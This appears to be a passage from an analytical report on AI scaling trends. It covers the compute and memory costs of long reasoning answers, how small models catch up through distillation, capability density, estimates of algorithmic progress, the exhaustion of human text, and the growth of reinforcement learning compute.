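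Training also affects how long a model's answers are. In *When2Think* (2026), Shim, Kim and colleagues started from a 1.5B model that averaged 14,195 tokens on AIME 2024 problems. They used reinforcement learning with a bonus for short correct answers, and made the bonus smaller on problems the model solved easily when it wrote at length. Answers became 28% shorter, while pass@3 rose from 46% to 56%. Other researchers trained the same starting model on the same problems and reached 58% with even shorter answers. A developer should therefore try to shorten a small model's answers before concluding that a larger one would be cheaper to run.

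### What long answers cost in memory

The estimate of 2N operations per token becomes too low for long answers. To write each new token, a model looks back over the earlier ones, whose stored representations take up memory called the key-value cache. The total cost of an answer of T tokens is roughly

2N·T + c·T²

where c depends on the size of the cache per token and on how slow the chip's memory is compared with its arithmetic.

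Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Kinetics* that the second term matters most for small models, because the cache grows much more slowly than the model. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 GB and needs another 3.5 GB to cache 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB to cache the same text.

By the 2N estimate, a 14B model writing 8,000 tokens uses as much compute as a 4B model writing 28,000. When Sadhukhan and colleagues also counted memory access, they found that the 4B model could write only about 9,000 tokens with the same resources. For the Qwen3 family, they advise increasing model size to about 14B before using more compute for longer answers or extra samples. In a second family, the threshold was 7B.

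This advice assumes a data centre that serves many requests at once, and a smaller model may still be better on a personal computer. The advice also depends on the model's design, because small models became competitive again when the researchers limited how much earlier text each token looks back at. *Think or Remember* (2026) calculates that in Qwen3.6-27B, where only 16 of the 64 layers look back over the whole text, looking back becomes the larger part of the running cost only after 124,000 tokens. If all 64 layers did so, this would happen after 30,000 tokens.

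Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, fixed the memory available to a single user instead of the compute. They tested Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 32B on AIME 2025, storing the parameters at 4, 8 or 16 bits each. A 1.7B model with 6,000 tokens per answer did better than a 0.6B model with 18,000, both at 8 bits. Extra memory helped more when used for a larger or more precise model if the current model took up less memory than a 4B model at 8 bits, and when used for longer answers if it took up more.

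Kim and colleagues found that drawing several samples and taking the most common answer was a good use of memory only for models at or above the same size threshold. The Train-to-Test laws favour drawing many samples from a very small model, but they assume that someone can recognise the correct one, whereas Kim and colleagues chose the answer by voting. They also used only models that were already trained, so their experiment cannot show whether a small model trained specifically for repeated sampling would do better.

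## What released models show and what forecasters can infer

The controlled experiments changed one or two things at a time, mostly in models far smaller than the ones people use. Released models are the only evidence at full scale, but developers change almost everything between releases. Small models now reach some reasoning scores that once required large ones, but it is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from data.

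### Small models with large models' scores

The table compares five open-weight reasoning models on four mathematics benchmarks, using the scores Yang and colleagues reported for their teacher models. The sizes and token counts come from the models' developers.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Disclosed synthetic pretraining text | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
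| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 37B | 14.8T | None | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 235B | 22B | 36T | Trillions of tokens | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5B | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 88.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 32B | 18T | Some, no figure | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 4B | 36T | Trillions of tokens | 87.3% |

The 4B model comes within four points of DeepSeek-R1 with less than a hundredth as many total parameters. Its pretraining used about 9,000 tokens per parameter, but because the model is so small, this took only about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1's base model needed. Wei and colleagues found that, in 2022, only very large models benefited from writing out their steps.

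The models differ more than their scores suggest. When scores are near 90%, a four-point gap means that the 4B model makes about 43% more errors than DeepSeek-R1. On the harder problems in *OckBench*, the 9B Qwen3.5 model was far behind the 397B one. Small models have caught up on particular tests, usually older ones.

More pretraining text doesn't fully explain this improvement. The Qwen team trained its small Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of its largest ones, so a large model contributed to the small model's score. Reinforcement learning and much longer answers also came into use during the same period. Test contamination is possible too, because competition problems and solutions circulate online and a corpus collected later may contain them.

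Disclosed training details show how much these other ingredients vary. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. For Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the same stage took about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters, it took about 10^23, yet the model's benchmark scores are comparable to DeepSeek-R1's.

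The two runs that used less compute both started from models already fine-tuned on other models' reasoning traces. Phi-4-reasoning learned from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra from DeepSeek-R1 itself. A forecaster who took 4 × 10^19 operations as the compute needed to teach a model to reason would omit the compute used to train o3-mini.

### Gains that pretraining loss does not record

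In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models, which allow a more direct check. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, released his company's figures. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

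A Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the numbers below. The capability score is Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
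| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. A larger model or more pretraining text should have lowered the loss, so neither can explain gains like these. Kaplan attributes them to reinforcement learning.

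Faster progress in pretraining also does not always bring equally faster gains in capability. 机器之心 cites an analysis by METR, an independent evaluation group, which found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026. Scores for OpenAI's models on a public capability index did not speed up by a similar amount. Forecasters therefore need separate assumptions about pretraining and about what comes after it.

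### Capability density

Forecasters can estimate a rate of progress from released models by tracking how small a model can be and still reach a given score. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. A 3B model that matches a 6B reference model has a density of 2.

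The law says that the highest density among released models, ρ, grows exponentially with time t:

ln ρ = A·t + B

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) applies the idea to computer security. It fits a trend to 29 open base models and finds a doubling time of about 3.3 months, or a factor of about 12 a year. If the trend held, a 7B model would match the performance that had required a reference-style 87B model a year earlier.

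Density counts parameters and ignores training compute, so a developer can raise it by training for longer. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a compute-optimal model of about 34 billion parameters, which gives it a density of about 4 relative to that model. It reaches this density without better data or a better method, but its training run uses about 5.5 times as much compute as the 34B model's. Density is also only a relative measure and depends on the benchmarks used, as *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges.

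The trend also doesn't apply to every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested recall of facts in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁·log₁₀(N) + β₂·months

A tenfold increase in parameters raised factual recall scores by about 15 percentage points. If density, or capability per parameter, had been doubling every 3.5 months, recall at a fixed model size should have risen by roughly another 15 points each year. It rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This agrees with the experiments on mixture-of-experts models, where recall depended on the total number of parameters. Reasoning scores per parameter did rise over the period, so a forecaster can expect small models to keep getting better at mathematics but has little reason to expect them to know many more facts.

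### How much compute a given ability takes

Other forecasters ask how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability is falling. A difficulty is that benchmarks go out of date within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(α·(capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and α is a constant for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Once models share a scale, capability can be related to training compute F:

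capability = k·ln F + b

Here k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share a recipe, so that only compute varied. They then used the average, 0.168, to calculate b for other models. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

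That central estimate is fragile, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Only three families had enough data:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

If every model in a family was trained on the same number of tokens, k measures only the gain from making a model larger, so it may not apply to models that grew in both size and training data.

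The word "algorithmic" can also mislead, because Ho and colleagues count everything that raises b, including better training data. Over the same period, the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better recipes would have supplied about 0.3 of that at constant compute, or slightly more than half, but the method cannot separate the effect of data from that of architecture.

#### Separating data from model design

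*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the effects of newer data and newer model design experimentally. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to heavily filtered collections of the whole web. At 10^19 operations, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

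This is the most direct evidence for data among public models, but the scale is tiny and the ten benchmarks were fairly easy and mostly multiple choice. Patel and Han also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. None of their comparisons isolates the effect of synthetic data.

The two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year, far below Ho's estimate of 6. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and other post-training, which explains some of the difference. Scale probably explains more. Many improvements do little at small compute budgets and become valuable only at large ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the advantage of the Transformer, the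 design behind current language models, over the older LSTM design is about 6-fold at 10^15 operations, 28-fold at 10^17 and, by extrapolation, 91-fold at the budgets of 2017. A yearly rate measured on the largest models may therefore be too optimistic for a developer with a small budget.

#### Higher estimates and Anthropic's disclosure

The rate also depends on which models one compares. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) follows the models that used the least training compute to reach each level of capability. By this measure, which includes post-training, the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. In a comment, a reader objects that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Both used a lot of compute for what they could do, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them.

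Anthropic's account is consistent with fast progress in algorithms. Kaplan says that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 in 2024, so these much stronger models used at most about 2.5 times as much. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there adds that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10^26 operations, because the claim covers only "most" models.

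The disclosure doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also use it to run experiments and produce synthetic data. The total for a single training run need not include the compute used to train its teacher models.

### When a forecast leaves out the teacher

Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their estimate for this reason. Suppose, for example, that a large model reaches some reasoning score after 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly the estimated total for DeepSeek-R1. A year later, an 8B model pretrained on 6.25 trillion tokens reaches the same score. Its own pretraining took 3 × 10^23 operations, one twelfth as many.

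Now suppose that the small model got there by training on a million of the large model's traces, each 10,000 tokens long. Writing the traces and training on them together take only about 10^21 operations, which is negligible. Training the teacher is not. If n students share that cost, the real gain in efficiency is

F_T/(F_S + F_T/n)

where F_T is the compute used to train the teacher and F_S the compute used to train the student.

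| Who pays for the teacher | Compute per student | Gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone else | 3.0 × 10^23 | 12 times |
| 100 students share it | 3.4 × 10^23 | 10.7 times |
| 10 students share it | 6.6 × 10^23 | 5.5 times |
| One student pays for all of it | 3.9 × 10^24 | 0.9 times |

The twelvefold figure is right for a developer who can download the traces, and for forecasting how soon cheap models will match today's best. Forecasting a level of reasoning that no model has reached requires a different rate, because no teacher exists at that level.

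If methods become twelve times more efficient each year, a developer with the large model's original budget would take about 22 months to reach a target that now requires 100 times that model's compute. If methods that need no stronger teacher improve only threefold a year, the older estimate that MIRI cites for pretraining, the same developer would need a little over four years. Someone with more money could train the teacher sooner, and small models might then reach the target within a year. The forecast for small models should therefore start from when a suitable teacher becomes available, unless reinforcement learning on the small model's own attempts can replace the teacher.

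Falling prices raise the same problem, because the price of a small model's answers need not cover the cost of training its teacher model. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

### How long human text will last

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and the value of repeating it. If the trends of the time continued, developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's earlier *Will we run out of ML data?* projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026, with central estimates in 2024.

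Most of the uncertainty comes from how heavily developers overtrain. If a model trains on r tokens per active parameter, a run of C operations needs

D = √(r·C/6)

tokens. The table applies this to Anthropic's figure of 10^26 operations, and also shows how large a run would have to be to use the whole stock.

| Tokens per parameter | Tokens needed at 10^26 operations | Compute that would use 300T tokens |
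| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 18T | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| 100 (5 times overtrained) | 41T | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| 2,000 (100 times overtrained) | 183T | 2.7 × 10^26 |

*Will we run out of data?* projected that developers would exhaust the stock of text by 2027 if they overtrained models fivefold, and by 2025 if they overtrained them a hundredfold. Patel and Han say that developers do overtrain some frontier models by up to a hundredfold, partly to save compute during reinforcement learning. Training runs below 10^26 operations would still fit within the stock. If better methods keep replacing compute, as Kaplan expects, demand for text will grow more slowly than the projections assumed.

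Running out of text would also not necessarily end progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that roughly coincided with the appearance of reasoning models. For reasoning, the supply of good mathematics and code is more informative than the total supply of text, and it is far smaller.

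Synthetic text can extend the supply of training text, but nobody has published a measurement of how far at frontier scale. The best available multiplier comes from Yu and Xiong, whose rewriting method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many unique tokens as repetition in models of up to 2 billion parameters. If the compute for a single run grows fourfold a year and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, the demand for tokens doubles each year. A multiplier in that range would postpone exhaustion by about two years. The gain could be larger for mathematics, where rewrites helped most, or smaller if rewriting helps large models less.

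### How long reinforcement learning can outgrow total compute

OpenAI trained o3 with 10 times as much compute as o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI took this to refer to reinforcement learning alone and asked how long such growth could last. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold. If reinforcement learning starts at 1/g of the largest training budgets, it catches up after

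ln g / ln(1000/4) years

which is 10 months for a gap of 100 and 15 months for a gap of 1,000. After that, it can grow no faster than the total. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid phase to end within about a year, and probably by 2026.

Later data fit the idea of a temporary boost. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of notes, nostalgebraist (2024) observed in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly doubled their rate of improvement once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If both jumps came from scaling up reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic was catching up with a change OpenAI had already made, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate a continuing acceleration from them. Other observers attribute the later jump to AI agents that help with research, and the public scores are too sparse to show which explanation is right.

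The total budget limits future growth in reinforcement learning compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. A company that already devotes half its training compute to reinforcement learning can at most double that share. Further growth has to come from a larger budget or cheaper computation.

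The supply of problems may become a constraint even earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers might struggle to find or generate enough hard, varied problems with checkable answers. Tan and colleagues saw overfitting when they reused problems heavily, which supports this concern. If problems do run short, ten times more compute would require new problems as well as new chips, and a forecast based on compute alone would be too high.
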